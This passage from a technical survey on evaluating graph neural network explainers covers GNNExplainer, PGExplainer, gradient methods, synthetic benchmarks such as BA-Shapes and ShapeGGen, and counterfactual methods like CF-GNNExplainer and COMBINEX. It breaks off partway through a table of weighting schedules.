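| Method | What it scores | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Attributes | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.83 / 0.96 |
| GNNExplainer with a node mask | Attributes | 0.74 / 0.97 | 0.83 / 0.97 | 0.79 / 0.97 |
| PGExplainer | Edges | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.91 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.86 |

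PGExplainer's ranking was no better than a random order in these models. On PubMed, deleting its lowest-ranked neighbours first did more damage than deleting its highest-ranked ones first. PGExplainer did somewhat better on GATs, with 0.75 and 0.86 on Cora, but it was still worse than the attribute-only methods.

PGExplainer is only one edge-based method, so its poor results don't show that attribute scores rank neighbours better than edge scores in general. Llorente and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which it also performed much worse than its inventors had reported. Comparing GNNExplainer's node mask with its own edge mask would have been fairer, but they didn't test the edge mask.

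They also measured changes in the predicted class's probability, which can fall without changing the label. They conclude that gradient methods outperform GNNExplainer on this measure, but with self-loops, their figures support that only for identifying the least important neighbours. For the most important ones, GNNExplainer matched or slightly outperformed the gradient methods on all three datasets, with both types of GNN.

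### What self-loops change

When Llorente and colleagues deleted every neighbour from a GCN with self-loops, 73% of the predictions on Cora and 76% on CiteSeer stayed the same. For most papers in these datasets, the model predicts the same class from the paper's own words alone, so no ranking of neighbours can explain those predictions.

If Illuminati's GCN behaved similarly, keeping only the classified paper would already have given an EP of about 75%. The choice of neighbours would matter mainly for the other 25% of papers, and 7.1 points is a large share of that.

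When Llorente and colleagues deleted all neighbours, only 17% of the predictions of a GCN without self-loops stayed the same on Cora. When they deleted only the neighbours to which a gradient method or GNNExplainer had given a nonzero score, 61% stayed the same. These methods had therefore given a score of exactly zero to neighbours that the GCN's predictions depended on.

The five-paper example from the first section shows how this happens. Paper A has links to B and C, and C has a link to D. In a two-layer GCN without self-loops, words move exactly two steps along the links. A's own words go to B and C and back, and D's words reach A through C. B's words reach A after one step but move on in the second, so they don't affect the prediction for A and B's attribute score is zero. Deleting B still removes one of the two routes by which A's own words return.

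In this node classification example, B matters for its edges and not for its attributes, so edge scores can identify it but an attribute-only ranking cannot. Illuminati's formula would probably handle this case because it credits B for receiving the message from A, which carries A's words. It gives no credit to the message from B to A.

PGExplainer found all the neighbours in this test, because it scores edges, but ranked them poorly. In GATs the problem almost disappeared. When all neighbours with nonzero scores were deleted, 22% to 24% of Cora predictions stayed the same, compared with 19% when every neighbour was deleted. A likely reason is that a GAT uses the receiving node's representation to set its attention weights. In the second layer, B's words are part of A's representation and can influence the prediction through those weights.

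### Separate grades for attributes and edges

*Measuring What Matters* provides the most direct evidence on the quality of edge-importance and node-attribute-importance scores in node classification. It evaluates eight explainers on Cora, BA-Shapes (a synthetic graph) and GitHub, a network of 37,700 software developers in which the task is to tell web developers from machine-learning developers. For each dataset, the benchmark explains 100 predictions from a two-layer GCN and 100 from a two-layer GAT.

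Its main measure, pertinence, compares a ranking with random orders. For edges, the software deletes the highest-ranked edge, then the next, and so on, and records the model's output for the original class after each deletion. It stops when the predicted class changes, when 100 edges are gone or when none are left. It then repeats the deletions in random orders. Pertinence is the share of points at which the explainer's order has pushed the output lower than a random order has:

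$$\text{pertinence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\big[C(k) < C_j(k)\big]$$

$C(k)$ is the output after the explainer's first $k$ deletions, $C_j(k)$ is the output after the first $k$ deletions in random order $j$, and $K$ is the number of deletions before the procedure stops. $N$, the number of random orders, is between 30 and 100.

A random ranking should score 0.5 on average, but only if none of the comparisons are ties. The inequality is strict, so a tie counts as a failure. If a share $t$ of the comparisons are ties, the average score falls to $(1-t)/2$.

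Ties are common in small neighbourhoods. Suppose that only two edges affect a prediction and that the class doesn't change before both are deleted. After one deletion, half of the random orders tie with the explainer because they have removed the same edge. After two deletions, all of them tie because both edges are gone. Even a perfect ranking would score only 0.25, and a random one would score 0.125. A score slightly below 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that a ranking is worse than random.

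The software replaces attribute values instead of deleting them, taking the new values from a typical node of another class. The ranking has one entry for each attribute of the explained node and one for each attribute of its neighbours as a group. The group's score for an attribute is the highest score that any neighbour has for it. For example, when the software reaches the neighbours' entry for the word "neuron", it replaces that attribute's value in all the neighbours at once.

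The table gives the results for node classification, averaged over the three datasets and both types of GNN.

| Explainer | Attribute pertinence | Edge pertinence |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 |
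| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 |

GNNExplainer does well on one kind of score and poorly on the other, and Deconvolution does the reverse. Input × Gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient, does well on both and takes only about a hundredth of a second. GraphMask scores 0.43 for edges, the same as a random ranking would if 14% of the comparisons were ties.

GNNExplainer's 0.54 also looks close to random, but ties may have lowered it too. Its edge ranking was only moderately worse than the best ranking on a second measure, the average number of deletions needed to change the prediction. GNNExplainer needed 42.8 deletions, compared with 37.0 for Integrated Gradients and 61.4 for GraphMask.

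### Why the two columns are not comparable

GNNExplainer scores 0.90 on node attributes and 0.54 on edges, but the two scores come from different tests, and the attribute test is probably easier. The gap therefore does not show that GNNExplainer identifies important attributes much better than important edges.

A paper in Cora uses only a small fraction of the dataset's 1,433 words. A random order therefore starts mostly with words that the paper doesn't use. The typical paper from another class usually doesn't use them either, in which case the replacement changes nothing. An explainer could beat this baseline just by ranking the words that occur in the paper ahead of those that don't.

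The results fit this suspicion. Input × Gradient multiplies by the attribute's value, so an absent word gets a score of zero. Integrated Gradients and LRP in their usual forms also give absent words zero, as does GNNExplainer in PyG, which the benchmark's software builds on. These four methods score between 0.87 and 0.94 on the benchmark. Saliency, Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution can give absent words high scores, and they score about 0.6. GraphMask doesn't fit the pattern. Ranking the paper's words in random order, ahead of the absent ones, would show how much of the 0.90 comes from this advantage.

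High attribute pertinence is also weak evidence that an explainer ranks nodes well. The test pools the neighbours' scores for a word and replaces that word in every neighbour at once, so it can reward an explainer for identifying "neuron" as important, but not for showing whether the word matters in B or in D. BA-Shapes is a partial exception, because each of its attributes identifies one node.

The comparison within the edge column is more reliable because it uses the same test for every method. On the same models, GNNExplainer scores 0.54 and a simple gradient method scores 0.86. GNNExplainer's masks therefore missed some of the available information about edge importance.

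### The weak-edge-mask explanation

This gap suggests another reason why combined rankings might beat edge-only ones. Illuminati learns its edge masks much as GNNExplainer does. If those masks are poor, multiplying them by a fairly good attribute score would improve the ranking, even if an accurate edge score would have been enough by itself.

Illuminati's own experiments provide some evidence for this. PGExplainer, which scores only edges, beat Illuminati's edge-only version on all five security datasets.

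| Dataset | Illuminati, edge-only | PGExplainer | Illuminati, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reentrancy | 83.4 | 84.9 | 93.4 |
| Infinite loop | 72.8 | 73.6 | 78.2 |
| CWE-415 | 82.9 | 90.1 | 88.0 |
| CWE-416 | 74.9 | 77.2 | 80.8 |
| CWE-476 | 80.2 | 92.2 | 97.3 |

Adding attribute scores to Illuminati's edge scores raised EP by 8.7 points on average. Switching to PGExplainer's edge scores, without any attribute scores, raised it by 4.8 points, so better edge scores might have supplied more than half of the benefit. The gains varied widely between datasets. PGExplainer's edge scores outperformed the combined ranking on CWE-415 and achieved most of the same gain on CWE-476. On Reentrancy, they raised EP by only 1.5 points, compared with 10 points from adding attribute scores. Weak edge scores therefore seem a poor explanation for the benefit of attribute scores on that dataset, unless PGExplainer's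 edge scores were weak too.

PGExplainer computes each edge score from the final representations of the nodes at both ends, so its scores can reflect attributes as well.

### Why a learned edge mask might be poor

*Measuring What Matters* attributes the weak results of GNNExplainer and GraphMask to their lack of access to the model's internals, which forces them to rely on noisy random perturbations. This can't fully explain GNNExplainer's weak results, because it adjusts its masks by gradient descent through the model.

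Plain edge gradients sometimes outperform GNNExplainer on real data. Jesse He and colleagues suggest this may be because GNNExplainer is insensitive to the size of the gradients. Its edge masks tend to follow the gradients' sign, so they hardly rank the helpful edges against one another. For one Cora paper in a two-layer GCN, the mask had a similarity of 0.957 to one that marked every edge with a positive gradient.

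The optimization may also stop too early, or at a different place each time. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, ran GNNExplainer five times on the same graphs with different starting values, and the edge rankings were often only weakly correlated. In a separate trial, the rankings were still changing after 1,600 steps. The paper covers only graph classification, so the problem may be smaller for the short computation graphs of citation networks.

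*Measuring What Matters* gives GNNExplainer's edge scores a stability of 0.96 out of 1 in node classification, which seems to contradict this. But its stability measure compares the values of the scores, not their order. An explainer that assigned every edge a random number between 0.26 and 0.30 would have a stability of about 0.97, although its ranking of the edges would change completely from one run to the next.

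Di Mauro and colleagues also examined the mismatch described earlier between PyG's edge masks, which leave the link counts alone, and tests that delete edges and so change the counts. Using Integrated Gradients, they built one ranking for each kind of removal and tested each ranking on both kinds. In nine of 11 combinations of dataset and GNN, each ranking did better on the kind of removal it was built for. With GNNExplainer, this happened in only four of 11.

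The mismatch could lower edge pertinence in *Measuring What Matters*, which tests GCNs and GATs by deleting edges. But it is unlikely to explain GNNExplainer's low score, because the gradient methods in PyG normally use the same kind of message mask and still reached 0.86 and 0.87.

### Evidence that edge masks can be good

In *A True-to-the-model Benchmark for Edge-level Attributions of GNN Explainers*, Nerini, Bonchi and Panisson (2025) found that GNNExplainer's edge scores can be almost perfect. They wrote a GNN by hand instead of training one, so they knew exactly how it made its predictions.

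Their GNN lets nodes vote. A node's attributes state its class, if known, and are all zero otherwise. With two classes, the first layer computes

$$H_v = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{u \in N(v)} X_u W\Big), \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $X_u$ is $(1, 0)$ for the first class and $(0, 1)$ for the second, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. If a node has three neighbours in the first class and one in the second, the sum of their attributes is $(3, 1)$. Multiplying by $W$ gives $(2, -2)$, and ReLU turns this into $(2, 0)$, a win for the first class. A second layer repeats the vote using the winners of the first.

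Nerini and colleagues count an edge as important if it belongs to a minimal set of edges whose removal brings the predicted class's probability down to 50% or less. In a single vote of three against one, removing one winning edge does not change the outcome, but removing any two produces a tie. Each winning edge belongs to such a pair, so all three are important and the losing edge is not.

They applied this GNN to Cora, PubMed and OGBN-ArXiv, a larger and denser citation network, and gave 80% of the papers their true class as an attribute. They graded each explainer by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 100 if every important edge scores higher than every unimportant one. On Cora, PubMed and OGBN-ArXiv respectively, GNNExplainer got 99.1, 99.1 and 95.3; Integrated Gradients got 99.5, 98.8 and 92.1; and Deconvolution got 91.3, 95.3 and 65.7.

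These results suggest that learned edge masks are not always poor. They also extend the earlier result with coloured nodes to real citation networks, where GNNExplainer's edge scores reflected the senders' attributes almost perfectly without a separate attribute score.

Several features of the benchmark made this easier than the task in *Measuring What Matters*:

- **More optimization.** Nerini and colleagues ran GNNExplainer for 10,000 steps because they saw its performance improve with more steps. In *Measuring What Matters* an explanation took 0.87 seconds on average, which is probably too short for more than a few hundred steps.
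- **A yes-or-no answer.** An explainer gets full marks for separating important edges from unimportant ones. It doesn't have to rank the important edges, which is where a mask that follows only the gradient's sign would fail.
- **A simpler GNN.** The votes do not depend on link counts or attention, so silencing a message has the same effect as deleting the edge.
- **No self-loops.** A node's own attributes don't enter its vote directly, so the benchmark leaves out the clearest case of an attribute that matters without any edge.

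GNNExplainer's low edge pertinence might reflect too few steps, a failure to rank important edges, or both. Running it for 10,000 steps on the trained models from *Measuring What Matters* would help distinguish these possibilities.

*GInX-Eval* found the reverse of the pattern in *Measuring What Matters*. In its tests on graph classification, GNNExplainer ranked edges well, while gradient methods and occlusion ranked them poorly. One likely reason is that *GInX-Eval* retrains the GNN after removing edges, which measures how useful the edges are to a model that can adapt to their absence, not how much the original model relied on them. If two edges carry the same information, a retrained model may perform well with either one alone.

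### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these benchmarks ranks the same nodes by edges, by attributes and by both. This would be feasible on Cora, whose computation graphs are small enough for fairly exact measurements.

Researchers could train one GCN and produce several sets of edge scores of differing quality: GNNExplainer scores after 100 and 10,000 steps, Integrated Gradients scores, and the measured drop in the predicted class's probability when each edge is deleted. They would use each set to rank the nodes twice, once with the edge scores alone and once after multiplying them by the same attribute scores. Everything else would stay fixed, including the rule for converting edge scores to node scores, the number of nodes kept and the presence of the classified paper.

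If weak edge masks explain Illuminati's advantage, the benefit of adding attribute scores should shrink as the edge scores improve, and should be close to zero for the measured drops. If edge importance is incomplete in principle, the benefit should persist even for the measured drops. The equations suggest a mixed result in a two-layer network. A good edge score should be enough for a neighbour that supplies its own words. When a neighbour mainly passes on another paper's words, an attribute score would help distinguish it from the source of those words, but could also rank it too low.

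The experiment would need two controls. The first is to shuffle the attribute scores among the nodes before multiplying, since a gain that remains after shuffling can't come from the attributes. The second is to report separately the papers whose predicted class stays the same when all their neighbours are removed. These are probably about three quarters of the Cora test set, and including them with the rest would hide most of the difference between a good ranking and a bad one.

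## Synthetic graphs with a known right answer

Researchers plant a pattern in an artificial graph to give an explainer something definite to find. But most of the early datasets contain only structural patterns, so a method can do very well on them without measuring the importance of node attributes.

### Patterns made only of edges

Ying and colleagues built three such datasets to test GNNExplainer. BA-Shapes is the graph with 80 five-node houses from the first section. Its base is a Barabási–Albert graph, in which a few nodes have many links and most have few, and the dataset also includes some random edges. Tree-Cycles is a binary tree with 80 six-node rings attached, and Tree-Grid has three-by-three grids instead of rings. The nodes have no informative attributes. A GNN needs some input, so researchers usually give every node the same value, and everything the GNN learns then depends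 on the links.

Ying and colleagues graded each explainer by treating its edge scores as predictions of which edges belong to the planted pattern. GNNExplainer was 17.1% more accurate on average than the alternatives, and 43.0% more accurate on Tree-Grid, the hardest dataset. This was a strong result in 2019, but the only alternatives were a simple gradient method and the attention weights of a graph attention network.

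An attribute mask can affect the prediction even in these graphs. If the mask multiplies a node's constant value by zero, it removes everything the node sends in the first layer. A node in a house could therefore get a high attribute score because its presence matters, although its attribute contains no information. The original GNNExplainer method prevents this by replacing masked values with random draws from the same attribute, which leaves a constant attribute unchanged. PyG, DGL and Illuminati only multiply by the mask, so a good attribute-only ranking from them on BA-Shapes would not show that the GNN had used attributes.

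### BA-Community

BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs and has eight classes, one for each combination of community and position. The nodes' attributes are random numbers whose distribution depends on the community. A GNN therefore has to use the links to find a node's position, and the attributes help it identify the community.

This is the only one of the four node-classification datasets that could test both kinds of score, but Ying and colleagues calculated accuracy only for edges. For attributes, they showed a heat map for one node, in which GNNExplainer highlighted the attribute that mattered while the gradient method gave high scores to irrelevant ones. The caption describes the attribute as important for the node's structural role, although the attributes were designed to mark the community. The heat map is weak evidence because it covers only one node and was judged by eye.

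BA-Community also has no right answer for node-specific attribute scores. Most of a node's neighbours belong to its community, so any of them can supply the same information. The design determines which attributes are informative, but not which nodes' attributes the GNN has to use.

### Different winners on synthetic and real graphs

In *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks by Extending Explainability Methods*, Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki (2021) found that success on BA-Shapes was a poor guide to success elsewhere. They adapted LIME, which explains a complex model by fitting a simple one to its behaviour. Their version weakens the messages on randomly chosen edges, records the GNN's output, and repeats this many times. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from the edge weights, and uses the coefficients as edge scores.

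They compared methods in three ways. On BA-Shapes, they checked the top five edges against the planted house. On a set of small molecules, they trained a GNN to recognize aromatic molecules and checked whether the top edges formed a benzene ring. On Cora and two other real networks, they deleted the top five edges one by one, plotted the fall in the GNN's output, and measured the area under the curve. Higher numbers are better on all three tests.

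| Method | BA-Shapes | Benzene rings | Cora | Coauthor | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 |
| LIME | 0.67 | 0.99 | 2.13 | 1.55 | 0.37 |
| Saliency (gradients) | 0.91 | 0.62 | 1.78 | 1.14 | 0.27 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Deleting each edge in turn | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.14 | 1.59 | 0.38 |

(Kasanishi and colleagues call the BA-Shapes figure recall, the share of the house's edges that a method finds. But a house has six edges, so five edges could give a recall of at most 0.83. The figure is more likely to be the share of the top five edges that belong to the house.)

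GNNExplainer easily beat LIME on BA-Shapes but was only slightly better than random on benzene rings. On the three real networks, LIME did much better than GNNExplainer and about as well as deleting each edge in turn, a method that has an advantage there because the test also deletes edges.

Kasanishi and colleagues suggest that LIME did worse on BA-Shapes because the nodes have no attributes. Edges carry node information, so weakening them has less effect if that information isn't meaningful. This can't be the whole explanation, because GNNExplainer and the saliency method also measure the effect of changing edges or messages, and both did well. A message with a constant value also carries information, because it indicates that the receiving node has another neighbour. Still, the results are a good reason not to choose an explainer for data with node attributes by its score on BA-Shapes.

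### ShapeGGen

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, introduced a generator called ShapeGGen that plants separate answers for edges, nodes and attributes. It is part of their GraphXAI software library. The generator works in four steps:

1. It grows many small graphs, each around a pattern such as a house.
2. It joins them so that, in the standard version, every node has either one or two patterns in its immediate neighbourhood. This number determines the node's class.
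3. It gives each node 11 attributes. Four are informative, meaning that their values depend on the node's class, and the others are not.
4. It records the right answers: the nodes in nearby patterns, the edges that connect them, and the four informative attributes.

Agarwal and colleagues grade explanations with the Jaccard index, which is the number of correctly selected items divided by the number of items in the explanation, the right answer or both. A perfect match scores 1. The table shows the results for a three-layer GNN on the standard graph.

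| Method | Edges | Nodes | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.135 | 0.148 | 0.281 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.152 | 0.102 | 0.281 |
| PGExplainer | 0.117 | 0.194 | Not tested |
| SubgraphX | 0.271 | 0.324 | Not tested |
| Gradient | Not tested | 0.193 | 0.306 |
| Integrated Gradients | Not tested | 0.142 | 0.278 |

The columns have different random baselines, so their numbers can't be compared directly. SubgraphX is clearly the best for edges and nodes. Part of its lead may come from the planted patterns being connected, since SubgraphX returns only connected groups. GNNExplainer is barely better than random for edges and no better for attributes. Even the best attribute method, a simple gradient, is only 0.025 above random.

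A second measure in the same experiment suggests that the GNN may hardly have needed the planted attributes, so the experiment may not show that explainers are bad at finding important attributes. Agarwal and colleagues kept only the top-ranked part of the input and measured how much the GNN's output changed, from 0 for no change towards 1 for a large one. The change was 0.419 when they kept randomly chosen edges but only 0.016 when they kept randomly chosen attributes, and no explainer's choice of attributes brought it below 0.015. Either the GNN made little use of the attributes, or the masking affected only the explained node while its neighbours supplied the same information.

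ShapeGGen counts the patterns near a node to determine its class, then uses the class to produce the informative attributes. The links and the attributes both predict the class, so a GNN that learns to use one can largely ignore the other. Agarwal and colleagues designed ShapeGGen to avoid redundant answers, but this redundancy remains. If the GNN learned only from structure, an explainer that correctly gave every attribute a low score would fail the attribute test.

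ShapeGGen can also vary the share of informative attributes. In the standard graph, four out of 11 attributes are informative. Agarwal and colleagues also generated one graph with eight out of 11 and one with four out of 21. They found that attribute explanations became less faithful to the model as the share fell, but described the differences as minimal. Because the same attributes are informative for every node, the test suits a shared attribute mask and can't show whether node-specific masks are more accurate.

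### Neighbours that differ and sparse attributes

A graph is homophilic if linked nodes tend to be alike, as in a citation network where papers mostly cite others on the same subject, and heterophilic if linked nodes tend to differ. Agarwal and colleagues generated both kinds and found that explanations were 56% more faithful on the homophilic graph, averaged over eight explainers.

ShapeGGen produces the heterophilic version by adjusting uninformative attributes, leaving the links and planted patterns unchanged. If the GNN used only structure, the explanations should therefore be similar. The drop in faithfulness suggests that attributes affect explanations even when the right answer is structural, although the GNN trained on the new attributes may also have learned something different.

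Later results are less consistent. In *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025) used ShapeGGen to make homophilic and heterophilic graphs with houses and with rings. They scored each explanation by how far the predicted probability fell when they set the attributes of the top-ranked nodes to zero. With houses, all four versions of Integrated Gradients did better on the heterophilic graph. The score of their own version, which follows paths through the graph, rose from 0.023 to 0.056. With rings, the three standard versions did worse on the heterophilic graph and had negative scores, meaning that the GNN became more confident when the attributes were set to zero. The effect of heterophily therefore seems to depend on the pattern and the method.

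Sloneker, Patel and colleagues (2024) focused on edges in *BetaExplainer*, which learns a probability distribution for each edge's mask value instead of a single number, so it can also show how uncertain each score is. They tested it on five ShapeGGen graphs, including a heterophilic one and one with few informative attributes. Its explanations were significantly more faithful than GNNExplainer's on all five. They also matched the planted edges better, but this difference was significant only on the standard graph and the one with many informative attributes, so the evidence for better accuracy is weakest on the graphs that were meant to be difficult.

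The comparison may also be unfair to GNNExplainer. Sloneker and colleagues list its settings for these graphs as 200 steps with a learning rate of 0.00001. GNNExplainer's usual optimizer changes each mask value by roughly the learning rate at each step. If they used it, each value would have changed by only about 0.002 in total, leaving the mask close to its random starting values.

To test sparse attributes, they simulated gene activity in cells of two types, with 100 genes as nodes, and replaced a random 25% or 50% of the values with zeros. The GNN had to identify the cell type. BetaExplainer's overall accuracy was similar to GNNExplainer's and SubgraphX's, but it had a significantly better F1 score, which combines the share of selected edges that are correct with the share of correct edges that are selected. In their best explanations, GNNExplainer selected only two edges and SubgraphX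 selected none.

All the methods scored low, partly because the graph that Sloneker and colleagues gave the GNN lacked many of the true links. It linked genes with correlated activity. When they stopped counting the missing links as errors, the scores rose sharply. They had no version of the data without added zeros, so the experiment doesn't show how much sparse attributes harm edge explanations. It also doesn't show whether attribute scores would help, because BetaExplainer scores only edges.

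### Labels that require both sources

Planting different information in the links and the attributes avoids ShapeGGen's redundancy. *B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) does this with a dataset of molecules. Each molecule contains a benzene ring with two atoms of the same halogen attached. The halogen is chlorine, fluorine or bromine, and the two atoms can be in three relative positions, which gives nine classes. Only the attributes identify the halogen and only the links identify the position, so a GNN has to use both to distinguish all nine.

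The planted answer is the ring's six carbon atoms and the two halogens, which makes the dataset well suited to comparing edge-only, attribute-only and combined rankings of nodes. Groß and colleagues didn't make that comparison. They tested GNNExplainer with an edge mask, Integrated Gradients, a GNN called GSAT that learns its own edge attention, and their own B-cos GNNs.

A B-cos GNN's output can be divided exactly into contributions from each attribute of each node, and adding up a node's contributions gives its importance. Groß and colleagues report that these scores matched the planted answers better than the alternatives did across their benchmarks. The method gives no separate edge score, but each contribution depends on the links through which the attribute reached the output. This is the reverse of the earlier argument that an edge score can already reflect attributes. The result suggests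 that one score can be enough if it accounts for both edges and attributes. However, the comparison is less direct because B-cos GNNs are different models from the ones the other methods explained.

*The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News* (2025) uses synthetic graphs that are either densely connected or star-shaped, and the shape determines the class. The attributes can be informative, partly corrupted or completely random, and one version shuffles them between nodes. The study tests predictions, not explanations, but an explainer could be run on the same graphs to see whether its attribute scores fall as the attributes become less informative. Since the shape always predicts the class, the design has no case in which only attributes matter.

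### When the GNN uses a different cue

On Tree-Cycles, a GNN can learn a shortcut instead of the planted pattern. In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) built a GNN out of decision trees so that they could read its reasoning directly. It classified Tree-Cycles perfectly without detecting a whole ring, by looking for nodes whose neighbours have two links. This works because most ring nodes have exactly two links, whereas in a balanced binary tree only the root does.

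This takes two layers, and in two layers a node can receive information along only four of the ring's six edges. An explainer that described this GNN correctly would therefore miss a third of the planted answer.

Conversely, an explainer can score well against the planted answer without showing what the model has learned. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a deliberately biased GNN trained on a dataset called MixMotif. A good explainer should have revealed the bias, but PGExplainer highlighted the planted patterns, much as it did for an unbiased GNN.

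*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares four explainers on simulated gene networks in which the signal is in a single gene, spreads from a hub to its neighbours, or spreads along a pathway. The GNNs had perfect test accuracy, so the authors attribute any differences to the explainers. But a GNN could recognize a hub pattern from the neighbours' attributes alone, in which case an explainer that left out the hub would describe the model correctly.

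### Other pitfalls of planted answers

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer published a list of such problems in 2021. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarizes it. One problem is redundant evidence. If part of a pattern is enough for the prediction, an explainer may leave out the rest. This could affect even the halogen dataset. When the two halogens are on neighbouring carbons, those four atoms may be enough to identify the class, but the planted answer also includes the other four carbons.

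A second problem arises when a GNN treats one class as the default. On BA-2motifs, the dataset of houses and rings, Müller and colleagues found that their GNN had learned to recognize only houses and labelled everything else as a ring. Its explanations for houses were correct, but in an example with a ring, only one of the five ring nodes scored highly, because nothing in the ring had caused the prediction.

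The right answer can also be too easy to find, because in many planted graphs it surrounds the explained node. A rule that gives nearby nodes high scores may then do well without using the GNN. Faber and colleagues proposed three datasets to avoid these problems, including the test with coloured nodes described earlier, in which a node's important and unimportant neighbours are equally close to it.

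*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) identifies further pitfalls in how researchers generate the data, measure accuracy and present the final explanation. In the early GNNExplainer experiments on synthetic datasets, for example, Ying and colleagues set the size of the final explanation to the size of the planted pattern, which a user with real data wouldn't know.

The choice of accuracy measure can also make a ranking look better than it is. Suppose a computation graph has 200 edges, six of which form the planted house, and an explainer ranks four wrong edges first and the six right ones next. The area under the ROC curve is 0.98, because the right edges still outrank nearly all the others. But only one of the top five edges belongs to the house. Average precision, which gives more weight to errors at the top of the ranking, is only 0.44.

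## Counterfactual tests of which changes alter a prediction

A counterfactual test does not require a planted answer. It involves searching for a small change to the input that changes the GNN's prediction, and treating whatever had to change as important. This tests whether part of a graph is necessary for the prediction, whereas EP keeps only the top-ranked nodes to test whether they are sufficient.

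Sufficiency and necessity can differ when evidence is redundant. In the five-paper example, B and C both supply the word "neuron", so either may be sufficient for the prediction about A, but neither is necessary.

### Measuring both properties

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, introduced a method called CF² (or CFF, for "counterfactual and factual") that looks for explanations with both properties. It learns an edge mask $M$ and a node-specific attribute mask $F$ by minimizing

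$$\lVert M \rVert_1 + \lVert F \rVert_1 + \lambda\,(0.6\,L_f + 0.4\,L_c)$$

The first two terms penalize the size of the explanation. $L_f$ is high unless the explanation alone gives the original class a clear lead over the next most likely class. $L_c$ is high unless removing the explanation puts another class clearly ahead. $\lambda$ sets the weight of $L_f$ and $L_c$ relative to the size penalty.

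Tan and colleagues grade explanations by the probability of sufficiency (PS), which is EP applied to the whole explanation, and the probability of necessity (PN), the share of predictions that change when the explanation is removed. They compared methods on a set of molecules that are mutagenic exactly when they have a nitro group on a benzene ring. GNNExplainer's explanations had a PS of 97% and a PN of 72%. CF-GNNExplainer, a counterfactual method, had a PN of 96% but a PS of only 7%, because deleting a few bonds breaks this pattern, but those bonds are too small a part of it to form it alone. CF² scored at least 97% on both measures.

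They also ran CF² on CiteSeer twice, explaining predictions first with edges and then with attributes. Removing about three edges changed 71.0% of the predictions, and removing about 63 attributes changed 74.6%. The percentages imply about 200 test papers, so the difference is only eight papers and could easily be due to chance.

### CF-GNNExplainer

*CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) changes a graph only by deleting edges. The method starts with every edge in place, gives each one an adjustable number, and deletes an edge if the sigmoid of its number is below 0.5. One part of the loss pushes the GNN away from its original prediction and applies only while the prediction is unchanged. The other part counts the deleted edges. After up to 500 steps, the method returns the smallest set of deletions it found that changes the prediction. Unlike PyG's edge masks, it recalculates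 each node's link count after each deletion.

In tests on synthetic datasets, CF-GNNExplainer found a counterfactual for 79% of nodes in Tree-Cycles, 93% in Tree-Grid and 61% in BA-Shapes. It deleted an average of 1.5 to 2.4 edges, depending on the dataset. At least 94% of its explanations for nodes in the planted patterns deleted only edges from those patterns.

When CF-GNNExplainer failed to find a counterfactual, its search had missed one that existed. Repeated random deletion found a counterfactual for every node in all three datasets, although on BA-Shapes it deleted an average of 503 edges.

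On graphs with informative attributes, there may be no counterfactual that edge deletion can find. Lucic and colleagues protect self-loops from deletion so that each node keeps its own representation. If a node's own attributes determine its predicted class, as in the earlier example of node T, no set of deletions can change the prediction. The three synthetic datasets could not reveal this problem because their nodes have no informative attributes. The problem is probably common in citation networks, where most of the GCN predictions that Llorente and colleagues studied stayed the same after every neighbour was removed. Lucic and colleagues left attribute changes for future work.

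### How COMBINEX works

Giorgi, Silvestri and Tolomei (2025), in *COMBINEX*, add attribute changes to this approach. Their method adjusts two sets of numbers together:

1. **Edges.** Each edge has a number that starts at 1. As in CF-GNNExplainer, a sigmoid turns it into a weight, and the edge disappears if the weight is 0.5 or less. The method can't add edges.
2. **Attributes.** A matrix $P$, with one entry for each attribute of each node, starts at 0 and holds the changes to the attributes. For a continuous attribute, the method adds the change directly. For a discrete one, it first limits the change with a tanh function, and the final version uses whole numbers. In both cases it clips the result to the attribute's permitted range.
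3. **Loss.** The method runs the GNN on the changed graph and computes

$$\mathcal{L} = \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{CE} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_E + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_X$$

4. **Update.** It adjusts both sets of numbers to reduce the loss, repeats this up to 500 times, and keeps the successful change with the lowest loss.

$\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ measures how far the GNN is from predicting the new class, and $\eta$ is 1 until the prediction changes and 0 afterwards. (The published pseudocode reverses this condition, but the text is clear.) $\mathcal{L}_E$ adds up how far the edge weights have fallen below 1. $\mathcal{L}_X$ is the absolute change for discrete attributes plus the mean squared change for continuous ones.

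The weight $\alpha$ sets the price of attribute changes relative to edge changes. Giorgi and colleagues tried a constant value and four schedules, where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the last:

| Schedule | Value of $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| Linear | $1 - t/T$ |
| Exponential | $e^{-t/\delta}$, where $\delta$ sets the speed |
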